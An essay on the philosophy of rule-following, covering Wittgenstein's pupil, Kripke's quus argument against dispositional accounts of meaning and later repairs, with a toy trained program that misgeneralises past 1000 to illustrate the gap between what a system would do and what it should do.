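# Following a rule: dispositions, standards of correctness, and what a trained system is supposed to do

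## Would and should: the terms of the question

Philosophers of language and mind who study rule-following ask what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another, and what makes the person's next step right or wrong. The modern discussion comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and much of the later literature responds to Saul Kripke's commentary on it, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The question is now also practical, because engineers build computer systems that learn what to do from examples and are then used on cases unlike those examples.

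Wittgenstein's best-known case, in section 185, is an arithmetic lesson. A teacher has trained a pupil to write out number series, so that at the order "+ 2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The teacher has tested him up to 1000 and found nothing wrong. Asked to continue past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil doesn't understand. He thought that was how he had to do it, and he insists that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may find it natural to take the order as other people would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He compares the pupil to someone who, when another person points, looks from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

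We can ask what the pupil will write after 1012, which rule he is following, and what he should write. Anyone who has watched him can predict that he will probably write 1016, without judging whether he is doing well. It is harder to tell which rule he is following, because what he has written fits both Wittgenstein's stepped rule and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 for ever after", which differ only from 2000 onwards. The teacher said "+ 2", so the pupil should have written 1002 after 1000. The answers to these questions can vary separately. A second pupil, who understands the order exactly as the teacher does, might lose count at 1000 and also write 1004, but he would have broken his own rule and would cross the number out when he noticed.

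No one in the story has to disagree about sums. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways an answer to an addition problem can be correct: it can be the true sum, and it can be the right answer given what the speaker means by "plus". The pupil may well grant that 1002 is two more than 1000, but he denies that he was told to write it.

Asked why 1002 is the right step, the teacher may first answer that it accords with the order as the teacher meant it. But the teacher was not thinking of the step from 1000 to 1002 when giving the order, let alone the step from 100034 to 100036. The teacher can reply that the pupil was to write the next number but one after every number he wrote, and that all the single steps follow from this. Wittgenstein answers that the question is what follows from that sentence at any given stage. The teacher may then claim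 to have known already that 1002 comes after 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this, and takes it to mean something like "if someone had asked me then, I would have replied 1002". He compares it to a person's claim that they would have dived in to rescue somebody who had fallen into the water. A claim about what the pupil should write has become a claim about what the teacher would have said, and philosophers disagree about whether anything is lost in the change.

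The same shift is easy to miss in the word "determine". Wittgenstein notes that people can train one another so thoroughly that they all take the same step at "+ 3", and that we may then say the order determines every step for them. Used this way, the word describes how they behave. It can also distinguish kinds of formula, as when we say that y = x² determines a value of y for each x and y ≠ x² does not.

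### Rules, accord and dispositions

A rule, in the sense philosophers use here, is something general that pairs situations with responses, including situations nobody has met yet. In *Epistemic Rules*, Boghossian (2008) observes that Kripke mostly treats rules as commands of the form "if C, do A", and that this form fits some rules badly. The rule for castling in chess, for example, permits a move but never requires it. So a rule may require one response in a situation or allow several.

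A response accords with a rule when the rule requires or allows it in that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone following "add 2" who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule, while continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. Accord depends only on the response and the rule, regardless of how the response came about, so "twelve" would accord with the rule here even if a parrot said it.

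A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A sugar lump that never touches water is still soluble. The conditions are part of the disposition. Quine (1970) remarked in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* that solubility would be an idle notion if it meant just the probability of dissolving, with no mention of being in water. The pupil may have had the disposition to write 1004 after 1000 throughout his lessons, and no test on smaller numbers would have revealed it.

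A standard of correctness is whatever divides responses into right and wrong, including responses nobody has given. The teacher's order, as the teacher understands it, sets such a standard, and by that standard 1004 was a wrong answer before the pupil wrote it. Statements about dispositions use "would", and statements about standards use "should".

### Fitting a rule and following one

Kepler's first law describes each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and the planets follow it closely. When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated for it, they revised their account of the forces acting on it. They supposed that an unknown body was pulling it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The teacher, by contrast, keeps the order and corrects the pupil. A mismatch between a rule and behaviour counts against the rule if the rule merely describes the behaviour, but against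 the behaviour if the rule is a standard.

Conforming to a rule means producing the responses it requires, for whatever reason, while following it means producing them because the rule requires them. The difference matters even when the behaviour is identical. Quine imagined two English grammars with quite different rules that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. The speech of native English speakers also fits both grammars, though Quine held that neither guides them.

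Boghossian argues that conforming to a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it. It is not necessary because someone following a rule can fail to notice that it applies, or can try to do what it requires and make a mistake. It is not sufficient because any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules, and nobody follows all of them. For example, infinitely many rules agree with everything the pupil has written up to 1000, and each is a candidate for the rule the pupil is following.

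Boghossian also warns against a third confusion, between following a rule and being open to criticism under it. Nora, at a roulette table, has a hunch that the next number will be 36 and bets all her money on it. The hunch is a one-off and she is following no rule, but an onlooker can fairly call her belief irrational, because a standard can apply to someone who has never adopted it.

Most of the disagreement about rule-following is over what it takes to act because of a rule. For Quine, a rule guides only people who know it and can state it. He was suspicious of the middle position he found in Noam Chomsky's linguistics, that speakers heed rules they cannot state, and he asked what evidence could show that a speaker heeds one grammar and not another that allows the same sentences. For Boghossian, a person follows a rule only if accepting it is their reason for doing what it requires. If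 someone accepts the rule of answering every email at once, and answers an email at once for that reason, they are following the rule. If a malicious scientist had wired their brain to reply on receipt, they would behave the same way without following it. Boghossian does allow a weaker sense of rule-following for brains and calculators, in which a rule that the device has somehow internalised explains its output but is not its reason for anything.

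In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit treats rule-following as a kind of control. Someone follows a rule when they intentionally try to conform to it and might fail. This sounds too deliberate for everyday judgement, which is mostly habitual, so Pettit also allows for standby control. A cowboy who strolls behind the herd singing still controls its direction if he would notice a stray and turn it back. Similarly, a person who calls something a tomato out of habit can still be following a rule, provided that biting into it and finding a pepper would make them stop and think.

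### Words and goals

Number series are the clearest examples, but little in the problem depends on numbers. A person who has learned the word "blue" has applied it to a limited number of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if the person means blue by it, the word is correct of an American postbox and incorrect of a ripe tomato, even for postboxes and tomatoes the person will never see. Meaning something by a word resembles following a rule in that past use is finite, the range of further cases is open, and only some ways of going on accord with the meaning or the rule.

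Intentions and desires, like rules, determine which actions accord with them. If someone intends to see Sartre's *No Exit* at a certain theatre on Wednesday, going there on Wednesday accords with the intention and staying at home to grade logic exams does not. Sometimes an observer has to infer the goal from conduct. Suppose a man buys a plain loaf at the corner bakery every Friday. One Friday the bakery has only seeded loaves, and the supermarket across the road has plain ones. If he wants plain bread, he should cross the road, and if he wants that baker's bread, he should stay. His earlier purchases fit both goals equally well, just as the series up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and the pupil's way of taking it. Knowing which shop he will choose would not tell the observer which one he should choose, because people sometimes go to the wrong shop for what they want.

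### Training, p and s

A trained system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from adjusting numbers, called parameters, using examples or rewards, rather than from instructions somebody wrote line by line. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters or more. The program turns an input into numbers, combines these with the parameters in a long chain of simple arithmetic, and turns the result into a response.

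A toy version with two parameters, b and c, shows the procedure. For an input x, let the program respond with

x + b + c·h(x),

where h(x) is 0 when x is below 1000 and 1 from there on. Suppose the parameters happen to start at b = 0 and c = 2. The trainer supplies an example: the response to 10 should be 12. The program responds with 10. A scoring formula, here the square of the error, gives 4, and lower is better. Elementary calculus shows which way to nudge each parameter to bring the score down. With a modest step size, b moves from 0 to 0.4, on the next example to 0.72, then to 0.98, and after forty rounds it is 2 to within a thousandth. At that point the program adds 2 to every number in the examples, nearly perfectly, though nobody wrote "add 2" into it.

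The training cases are the inputs on which the trainer scored or corrected the responses. If all of them are below 1000, the program multiplied c by zero every time. Changing c would never have changed the score, so training leaves it at its starting value of 2, and the finished program responds to 1000 with 1004.

Real systems seldom have a parameter so separate from the examples. Most of their parameters affect the responses to many inputs, and it takes experiments to find out how such systems respond in new cases. But the training steps are much the same. The system receives an input and produces a response, the response is scored, and the parameters are adjusted slightly. This is repeated very many times. Sometimes there is no model answer, so a person or another program grades the response, and the adjustment makes highly graded responses more likely. Then the developers stop adjusting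 the system and people use it on their own inputs.

Once training stops, the system amounts to a fixed mapping p from inputs to responses, where p(x) is the response to input x. The input includes everything the system has to go on, such as the earlier part of a conversation. Many systems, including language models, choose responses partly at random. For these, the mapping gives probabilities, where p(y | x) is the probability of response y to input x. In both cases, p covers even inputs that nobody will ever type. It is a complete description of what the system would do, fuller than anyone could give for a human pupil, who keeps learning and forgetting.

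A standard s assigns to each input the response the system should give, or a set of acceptable responses. For a trained system, people usually care about the intended rule, which is the one that those responsible for the system want it to follow. They convey this rule mostly through examples and scores, though some AI companies also write it down. The system is wrong at x, by the standard s, when p(x) is not a response that s assigns to x.

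Here is the trained toy program next to two standards: "add 2" as the teacher means it, and the stepped order that came naturally to Wittgenstein's pupil.

| Input x | p(x), what the program responds | s₁(x), "add 2" | s₂(x), "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 602 | 602 | 602 |
| 1000 | 1004 | 1002 | 1004 |
| 2000 | 2004 | 2002 | 2006 |

The program is wrong at 1000 and 2000 by s₁, only at 2000 by s₂, and never by a third standard, "add 2 below 1000 and 4 from there on". The p column is the same under all three, and nobody could tell from it alone which of its entries are mistakes, even after reading b and c in the program. Probabilities alone also don't identify the mistakes. If a system responds to 1000 with 1002 nine times in ten and with 1004 the tenth time, 1004 isn't the error just because it is rarer. Someone may hold that s depends on p, for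 instance that the right response is the one the system would settle on after checking its work, but that claim needs its own argument.

Philosophers give two broad kinds of answer to the question of where the standard comes from when a person follows a rule. On dispositional accounts, how the person would respond in suitable conditions determines which rule they are following, and so which next step is right. On normative accounts, a rule is a standard that the person can fail to meet, and facts about what they would do do not settle what they should do. Kripke argued against the dispositional answer using "quus", an invented rival to addition. He held that whatever he might be disposed to do, "there is a unique thing that I should do" (quoted in Pettit).

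## Kripke's argument against the dispositional account

Kripke presents his argument through an imaginary sceptic who questions a speaker, Jones, about a sum. Suppose she has added many numbers, all below 57. When asked for 68 + 57, she works it out, checks it and answers 125. The sceptic tells her that to go on using "+" as she always has, she should answer 5.

He isn't disputing the arithmetic, and he agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. His suggestion is that in the past Jones used "+" for a different function, which Kripke calls quaddition, or "quus", and writes ⊕:

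x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

So 20 ⊕ 30 is 50 and 56 ⊕ 56 is 112, just as in addition, but 57 ⊕ 1 is 5, and so is 68 ⊕ 57. The function is odd but perfectly well defined, as the lecture notes *Kripkenstein* (2009) stress. (The nickname fuses Kripke with Wittgenstein. Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and he did not endorse it himself.)

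Although most adults have added numbers far above 57, nobody has added more than finitely many pairs, so there is always some number larger than any that Jones has added, and the sceptic can put the break there instead. His argument also works outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells Kripke's example of the word "table". A tabair is a chair at the foot of the Eiffel Tower or a table anywhere else. If Jones has never used the word "table" at the Eiffel Tower, everything she has called a table was also a tabair. The sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant table rather than tabair.

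The sceptic starts with what Jones meant in the past because, if he doubted what she means now, the two of them could hardly hold the conversation. But if nothing made it true yesterday that she meant plus, he can make the same case tomorrow about what she means today.

### The premises

*Kripkenstein* arranges the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. If Jones meant plus and not quus by "+", some fact about her made it so.
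2. There is no such fact.
3. So it is not true that Jones meant plus and not quus.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. People could have decided to use "+" for quaddition, just as they could have decided to write numbers in base two. If they had, something about them would have been different, and the sceptic asks what that difference would have been.

Kripke supports premise 2 by elimination, considering the candidate facts and rejecting each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten candidates. The sceptic lets Jones cite anything in her behaviour, her body or her private mental life, and grants that her memory is perfect, so if she still can't produce the fact, ignorance is not the reason.

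A successful candidate has to meet two conditions. The extensionality condition requires an account of which rule someone follows to pick out the right answer in every case. For "+" it must pick out 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, 125 for 68 + 57, and so on without end. The normativity condition requires the account to show why the rule-follower should give that answer, and not only that they will. Kripke writes that the fact must "show how I am justified in giving the answer '125'". Otherwise, he thinks, the sceptic is right to call the answer arbitrary. The names of the conditions come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports wide agreement on extensionality and a long dispute about what the normativity condition requires.

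### Past answers, instructions and images

Jones's past answers can't establish that she meant addition, because every one of them was both a sum and a "quum". She might protest that addition is a far simpler account of those answers. Kripke replies that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is such a fact. James Shaw, a contributor to Verheggen's volume, thinks this overlooks a plainer answer. On his view, regularity of use is part of what sometimes makes it true that a word has a certain meaning, rather than evidence that it does. He thinks Jones meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the good applications that she and others have made. But Shaw does not try to meet the normativity condition.

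Jones may also object that she learned addition as a general instruction, not as a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together and counts the lot. With 68 and 57 marbles she will get 125. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made the heap by joining two others, at least one of which held 57 marbles or more. In that case the answer is 5. All her earlier work with marbles fits both words. The school method of adding in columns doesn't help either, because Jones would have to explain it in further words and symbols, which the sceptic can also reinterpret. *Kripkenstein* adds that many people mean addition by "+" and couldn't state any such method.

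The regress of interpretations arises because Jones also has to apply any instruction for applying a rule, and the sceptic can ask what makes one way of applying that instruction right. If she offers a further instruction, he can ask the same question about it. If she insists that nobody could misapply a particular instruction, she has to explain what rules out misapplying it, which is what he wanted to know about "+". Wittgenstein's teacher got into the same difficulty when he explained "+ 2" as writing the next number but one.

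Kripke thinks the regress underlies the paradox that Wittgenstein states in section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Any course of action accords with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so there is neither accord nor conflict. According to Verheggen, most of Kripke's early critics thought that Wittgenstein stated the paradox to expose a mistaken assumption behind it, and that he never accepted it as a problem in need of a solution.

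It would not help Jones to say that, whatever her words, she silently intended to add, because the sceptic can ask what makes that an intention to add rather than to quadd. Boghossian (1989) argues in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that such doubts extend from language to thought. Some philosophers hold that words get their meaning from thoughts, and others that thoughts get their content from language. On either view, an argument against linguistic meaning or mental content would rule out both.

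Mental images and feelings don't settle what Jones means by "+" either. She may picture two heaps of marbles sliding together whenever she sees the sign, but that picture fits both counting and quounting. Kripke also imagines that the sign gives her a headache with its own special quality, but it is hard to see how she could use the headache to decide whether to answer 125 or 5.

### What Jones would have answered

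Jones's dispositions seem to distinguish meaning plus from meaning quus. Yesterday, before anyone had asked her for 68 + 57, it was already true that she would have said 125, whereas someone who meant quus would have said 5. On the simple dispositional account, as Kripke states it, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer every question of the form "x + y" with the sum of the two numbers, and to mean quus is to be disposed to answer with their quum.

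The account also avoids the regress. Jones just has her disposition, the way a sugar lump has its solubility. She doesn't consult it and then work out how to apply it, so the sceptic has no instruction to reinterpret.

Write d(x, y) for the answer Jones would give if somebody asked her for x + y. The account is then that she means the function f for which

f(x, y) = d(x, y) for every pair x and y.

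If d(x, y) is the answer a speaker is disposed to give when asked for x + y, then d is addition only if d(x, y) exists for every pair of numbers and always equals x + y. Kripke's finitude objection is that d(x, y) doesn't exist for most pairs, and his error objection is that it has the wrong value for some. His normativity objection would remain even if d matched addition everywhere.

Kripke works with sums, but the dispositional account extends to other words. On this account, a person's word "horse" stands for whatever property the person is disposed to apply it to. Boghossian argued that the most influential theories of meaning and mental content of the 1980s were elaborations of this idea, so Kripke's argument bears on much of the theory of meaning.

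### Finitude

If Jones were asked to add two numbers of ten billion digits each, she would need about 317 years to read the first one at a digit a second. She would die long before she could answer, so she has no disposition to give their sum. But the numbers still have a sum, and if Jones means addition by "+", that sum is the right answer.

The sceptic can now redefine his function. The new version, which the Internet Encyclopedia calls "skaddition", agrees with addition for all pairs small enough for Jones to have any disposition to add them, and its value is 5 for all others. Jones's dispositions excluded the original quus because they covered questions that nobody had put to her, but they fit addition and skaddition equally well. So on the dispositional account, nothing makes it true that she means addition. If she does have some response to enormous numbers, such as giving up after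 an hour, the problem is worse, because the account then implies that "+" requires giving up.

Boghossian restates the objection for "horse". The word applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri and to horses that died thousands of years ago, but Jones will never be in a position to apply it to any of them. So her dispositions to use the word fit the meaning "nearby horse" just as well as "horse".

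A defender will want to reply that Jones would give the sum if she lived long enough and had a large enough brain. Boghossian thought in 1989 that Kripke had not ruled out such replies. *Rule-following and finitude*, by contrast, takes it as established that the objection succeeds against dispositional accounts, and examines what human finitude implies for other views of meaning.

### Error

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the error objection with Smith, who always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down 8, drops the 1, then adds 1 and 1 to get 2, so she answers 28. For 47 + 25, she answers 62 instead of 72. She correctly answers 23 + 45, which needs no carrying.

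Most people would say that Smith is adding, but badly. The dispositional account rules this out. All her answers match addition without carrying, so according to the account that is the function she means by "+", and 28 is the correct answer to "19 + 19" as she uses the sign. A defender can't reply that she intends to give the sum and fails, because the account was supposed to explain, from her dispositions alone, what makes it true that she intends one function and not another.

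Smith is a harder case for the simple account than someone who slips once. If Jones miscopies a digit one afternoon, a defender can say that her standing disposition to give the sum failed to show itself that time, but Smith's standing disposition produces her mistakes. Boghossian gives an example that involves no carelessness. On a dark enough night, a person who knows what horses are will reliably call a cow that looks enough like a horse "a horse". The simple account therefore implies that their word "horse" means horse or cow, and that they are right on the dark night.

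Boghossian identifies a second difficulty. If the correct answer is by definition the one a person is disposed to give, then no one can be disposed to make a mistake. So besides getting the meaning of Smith's "+" wrong, the account rules out her being disposed to use it incorrectly.

Philosophers classify the error objection differently for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia places it with finitude, under the extensionality condition, whereas the Internet Encyclopedia and Boghossian treat it as a matter of normativity. Both classifications are partly right. The account fails the extensionality condition because it yields 28 where the answer should be 38, and because it does not distinguish addition from skaddition. It also leaves no gap between what Smith would say and what is correct, which is a failure of normativity and leads to Kripke's last objection.

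### Normativity

Even if somebody repaired the dispositional account so that it picked out addition for both Jones and Smith, with the right value for every pair of numbers, Kripke thinks it would still describe the wrong kind of relation. He holds that the relation of meaning and intention to future action is "normative, not descriptive".

Jones is tired one evening when she is asked for 68 + 57. She forgets to carry and answers 115. A friend who had predicted 125 would have to reconsider how reliable she is in the evenings, but could still say that she meant addition by "+". The mistake is in her answer, as it was in the pupil's when he wrote 1004. Kripke objects that the dispositional account treats what Jones means as a basis for predicting her answers, when it is a standard for judging them.

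Kripke argued that being disposed to give an answer does not justify giving it. When the sceptic asks Jones why she should say 125, she cannot justify her answer by replying that she was going to say it anyway, because someone disposed to say 5 could offer the same defence. Kripke held that almost all the objections to the dispositional account reduce to this one.

How strong it is depends on what "should" means here. On Boghossian's modest reading (1989), the normativity of meaning is only the familiar fact that if "green" means green, it is correct to apply the word to green things and incorrect to apply it to others. An account might then satisfy the condition by identifying, without relying on the notion of meaning, exactly those dispositions that lead a speaker to use a word correctly. Kripke would insist that something was still missing, and Boghossian asks what it could be. Perhaps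 the dispositions would also have to amount to a standard that the speaker is moved to satisfy, but Boghossian saw no way to decide in advance whether they could.

Other philosophers take Kripke to mean that meaning imposes obligations on speakers regardless of what they want. Many of them, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, deny that it does. If a cheat tells a customer that 68 + 57 is 130, what she says is false because she means addition by "+". She probably shouldn't have said it, but that is because cheating is wrong, and it is not obvious that she has also broken an obligation imposed by the meaning of "+".

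Kripke writes that if he intends to accord with his past meaning of "+", he should answer 125. This conditional wording makes his point easier to defend. On accounts like Pettit's, someone following a rule has such an intention, so the "should" has a natural source for rule-following even if it has none for words in general. But the objection then depends on the claim that facts about dispositions could not amount to such an intention. Kripke's arguments about finitude and error support that claim for the simple account, but they do not show that it holds for every account one could build from dispositions.

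### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

Kripke also rejects the remaining candidates, including the workings of a calculating machine and the idea that meaning addition is a primitive state, one that consists in nothing else. If he is right, nobody ever means anything by a word. He calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a response that accepts the argument and appeals to the speaker's community.

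Kripke's sceptic and David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, both start from a limited number of past cases, but they raise different problems. Hume asked what reason people have to expect the future to resemble the past, for example to expect that bread will nourish them tomorrow because it always has. His problem concerns evidence, since there will be a fact about tomorrow's bread, and whoever eats it will find out. A being who already knew everything that ever happens would have no problem of induction, but according to Kripke's sceptic, that being could search Jones's whole mind and history and still find nothing that made it true that she meant plus.

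Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several candidate rules, though one of them may be the rule in fact followed. Indeterminacy means that no fact, known or unknown, makes one candidate the rule followed. The man who buys a plain loaf every Friday has a goal that his purchases leave underdetermined, and an observer could learn more by asking him or by waiting for a Friday when there are no plain loaves. Jones's past answers likewise leave her rule underdetermined, and we can accept this without accepting any of Kripke's disputed steps. The sceptic concludes that her rule is indeterminate, and he needs the whole argument by elimination to reach that conclusion.

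Quus looks even more like "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a thing is grue if it is green before some time t and blue from then on. Before t, every emerald that anyone has examined fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and Goodman asked why the observations support only the first. He assumed that we know what "green" and "grue" mean, and anyone who waits until t can check the emeralds. Kripke asks what makes it true that Jones means green, and not grue, by the word "green". Waiting doesn't answer that, because if she refuses to call a blue emerald "green" after t, the sceptic can tell her that she always meant grue and has misapplied her own word, as he told her about 125.

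Kripke called the problem the most radical and original that scepticism had produced, but he also compared it with the work of Hume, Goodman and others. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds it strange that he did both. It is less strange if he was comparing the patterns of the arguments. In all of them, a finite set of cases permits more than one continuation. Hume and Goodman doubt our reasons for expecting one continuation, while Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is a fact about which continuation accords with what Jones meant.

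### Is the problem about facts or about knowledge?

This way of separating Kripke from Hume relies on a reading that not everyone shares. Kripke writes much of the argument as a demand that Jones justify her answer, so the problem sounds like one about knowledge. Boghossian maintains that the problem is "constitutive, not epistemological", meaning that it concerns what meaning consists in, not how anyone knows about it. He argues that a sceptic about knowledge would exploit the limits of what Jones can find out, whereas Kripke's sceptic removes those limits. On this reading, the argument could be presented without the conversation.

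Hannah Ginsborg disagrees in *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024). She agrees that the conclusion is about whether there is such a thing as meaning, but she thinks the argument for it has to go through a claim about knowledge. By Verheggen's account, Ginsborg starts from Wittgenstein's pupil, who doesn't understand "+ 2" if he doesn't know that he should say 1002 after 1000. Similarly, if Jones can't know that 125 is the right way to go on from her earlier uses of "+", she doesn't understand the sign and so means nothing by it. On this view, the argument needs the sceptic's opening challenge.

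Ginsborg also thinks the usual reading makes the sceptic too easy to answer. If the sceptic is only asking for a fact, Jones can say that meaning addition is a fact in its own right and needn't consist in anything else. Alexander Miller defends the usual reading in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024). He denies that this answer is easy, because anyone who gives it still has to explain how Jones can know without inference what she means by a word, even though meaning something has consequences for what she does in situations she has never considered. He also argues that the usual reading fits Kripke's text better.

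The sceptic's offer of unlimited access to the facts is strong evidence for Boghossian and Miller's reading, but the normativity condition is phrased in terms of justification, which gives Ginsborg's reading some support. Which reading we choose affects what would count as an answer to the sceptic. On the usual reading, Jones must identify a fact that makes "+" mean addition. Ginsborg thinks that Jones can know that 125 is the right continuation of her earlier answers without knowing what "+" meant in them, and that this knowledge answers the sceptic even if nobody can say what meaning consists in. Miller thinks it answers neither version of the challenge.

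On both readings, the examples of skaddition and Smith's 28 show that the simple dispositional account does not pick out the right function. On Ginsborg's reading, the account has a further problem, because Jones could be disposed to say 125 without knowing that 125 was right.

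## Attempts to repair the dispositional account

Philosophers who defend dispositional accounts of rule-following have mostly tried to change which dispositions count. A dispositional account is meant to explain what it is to mean addition, so it can't use the notions of meaning, intending or following a rule to pick out the relevant dispositions. Critics usually object that a repair still relies on one of those notions.

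### Sums too long to finish

Simon Blackburn answered the finitude objection in 1984 by pointing out that ordinary dispositions also cover infinitely many cases. A fragile glass could break at infinitely many places and times. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we credit the glass with this extended disposition by imagining that the dispositions it has on Earth operate elsewhere. Blackburn thinks we can extend Jones's dispositions too. The answer she would accept for two numbers of ten billion digits each is the one she would reach by repeating, often enough, the procedures she is disposed to use.

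But using a procedure is already following a rule, so Blackburn can't assume that Jones does it. He can say only that her answers to manageable sums, which fit skaddition as well as addition, would carry over to unmanageable ones. Boghossian, in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (2015), also denies that the two cases are alike. The glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same glass with the same physical structure, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to finish the sum. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody concludes from this that she is capable of becoming world champion.

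Kripke also worried that what an idealised Jones would answer depends on what she means. She would give the sum if she meant addition and the quum if she meant quaddition, so a defender who insists that she meant addition all along is assuming what the sceptic questions. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, thinks the problem remains even if we leave her intentions out, because the appeal to ideal conditions takes a standard of correct answers for granted.

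A more modest idealisation would keep Jones's brain as it is and give her a very long life with plenty of paper and pencils. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, accepts that these dispositions would be her own, but points out that extra paper would not help people with incurable tendencies to make mistakes. Smith, who never carries, would still make the same mistakes.

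Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) takes another way round the enlarged brain. To add in columns, Jones only ever has to add two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps, and she can already do all of them. Guardo illustrates the idea with an adder so slow that he would die before finishing the fourteenth column of

714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825.

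The person adding is disposed to do every step that leads to 945,366,953,405,264, though he isn't disposed to give that answer. Warren calls his dispositions to do the steps a composite disposition to give the sum.

Guardo finds this promising as an answer to finitude, but he compares having a composite disposition to owning the bricks for a house. If a speaker is actually disposed to give some other answer to a very long sum, he sees no reason why the composite disposition should count for more. The sceptic can add that a person who meant skaddition might well be disposed to do the same 200 steps, and would differ from Jones only over numbers that neither will ever reach. The steps amount to addition if we keep combining them in the same way for ever, but the sceptic asks what makes that the right way to combine them.

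### Normal conditions

Warren's answer to the error objection is more elaborate. He holds that Jones means addition by "+" if and only if she has a general disposition, across normal situations, to give the sum as her stable answer. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. She is not drunk or exhausted, for example, and there are no mind-bending chemicals in the air. A disposition is general across a class of situations if she acts on it in the overwhelming majority of them. An answer is stable if checking and rechecking tends to produce it again. That is, if w(n) is the number of times she gives some other answer in n independent attempts, then

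w(n)/n → 0 as n grows.

For the longest sums, composite dispositions stand in for ordinary ones.

This deals well with the evening when Jones was tired and answered 115. If she were rested and checked her work, she would say 125, so 115 was a mistake. Warren's example is a man who forgets to carry the 1 at the seventeenth step of a long sum. He has miscalculated the sum, rather than correctly calculated some other function, because in normal situations he is stably disposed to carry at that step.

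Smith is a harder test for Warren's definition. Suppose she is rested and sober, and answers 28 every time we ask her for 19 + 19. Her disposition is general, her answer is stable, and nothing seems to be interfering with her thinking. The definition therefore implies that she means addition without carrying, and that 28 is correct.

A defender can call Smith's failure to carry an interference only if we already know that she means addition. If she means addition without carrying, her method is working perfectly and nothing is being interfered with. Warren can identify some interferences without mentioning meaning, by looking at the circumstances in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved. People answer differently without oxygen, but we needn't say that oxygen interferes with their thinking, because they evolved breathing it. We may be able to use selected functions, the effects for which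 evolution kept a mechanism, to show that alcohol interferes with thought. It is hard to see how we could use them to show that Smith ought to carry, since people evolved long before anyone added in columns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia states the circularity charge more generally. The dispositions Warren describes fit both a speaker who means addition and answers correctly and one who means some other function and reliably answers wrongly. There are infinitely many such functions, and the only obvious way to exclude them all is to include in the definition of "normal" that the speaker means addition. This version of the charge is a little hasty, because Warren could reply that meaning addition consists in having these dispositions, so no one could have them and mean another function. Smith's case is better evidence against him, because most people already think that she is reliably wrong.

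Warren admits that some errors will survive in normal situations, where "rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net" (quoted in Berg). Berg takes this to concede the whole argument. He asks what standard the surviving errors violate if dispositions in normal situations set the standard. Warren can answer this for occasional slips, which depart from what the speaker does in the overwhelming majority of cases, but not for errors that are the speaker's general practice.

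Berg also shows that the stability condition admits strange rivals to addition. One such rule requires 5 on every prime-numbered attempt Jones makes at 68 + 57, and 125 on all the others. If she always answers 125, she breaks this rule on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. But primes account for only 168 of the first 1,000 attempts and 78,498 of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero, so this rule passes the stability test as well as addition does. Warren could insist on the function with the fewest exceptions, but a function constructed to count all of Jones's slips as correct would then have fewer exceptions than addition.

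Guardo's Privilege Argument would stand even if Warren found conditions that yielded the right function for everyone. Jones is disposed to say 125 when sober and perhaps to say 5 under LSD, and she has both dispositions now. Guardo asks why the sober one should settle what she means. Replying that she gets sums right when sober is circular, because 125 is right only if she means addition, and the sober disposition was supposed to establish that she does. It doesn't help much that people are usually sober, since an answer isn't correct just because it is common.

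This argument doesn't depend on the disputed claim that meaning imposes obligations. When Guardo talks about what Jones ought to say, he means what she ought to say if she wants to tell the truth. He also thinks he is asking for no more than other reductions provide. Neuroscientists who identify stored general knowledge with facts about the neocortex can cite evidence from brain lesions and imaging, and can sketch how the mechanism might work. Dispositionalists haven't offered anything comparable to explain why one kind of disposition fixes the standard and another doesn't.

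### The whole pattern of dispositions

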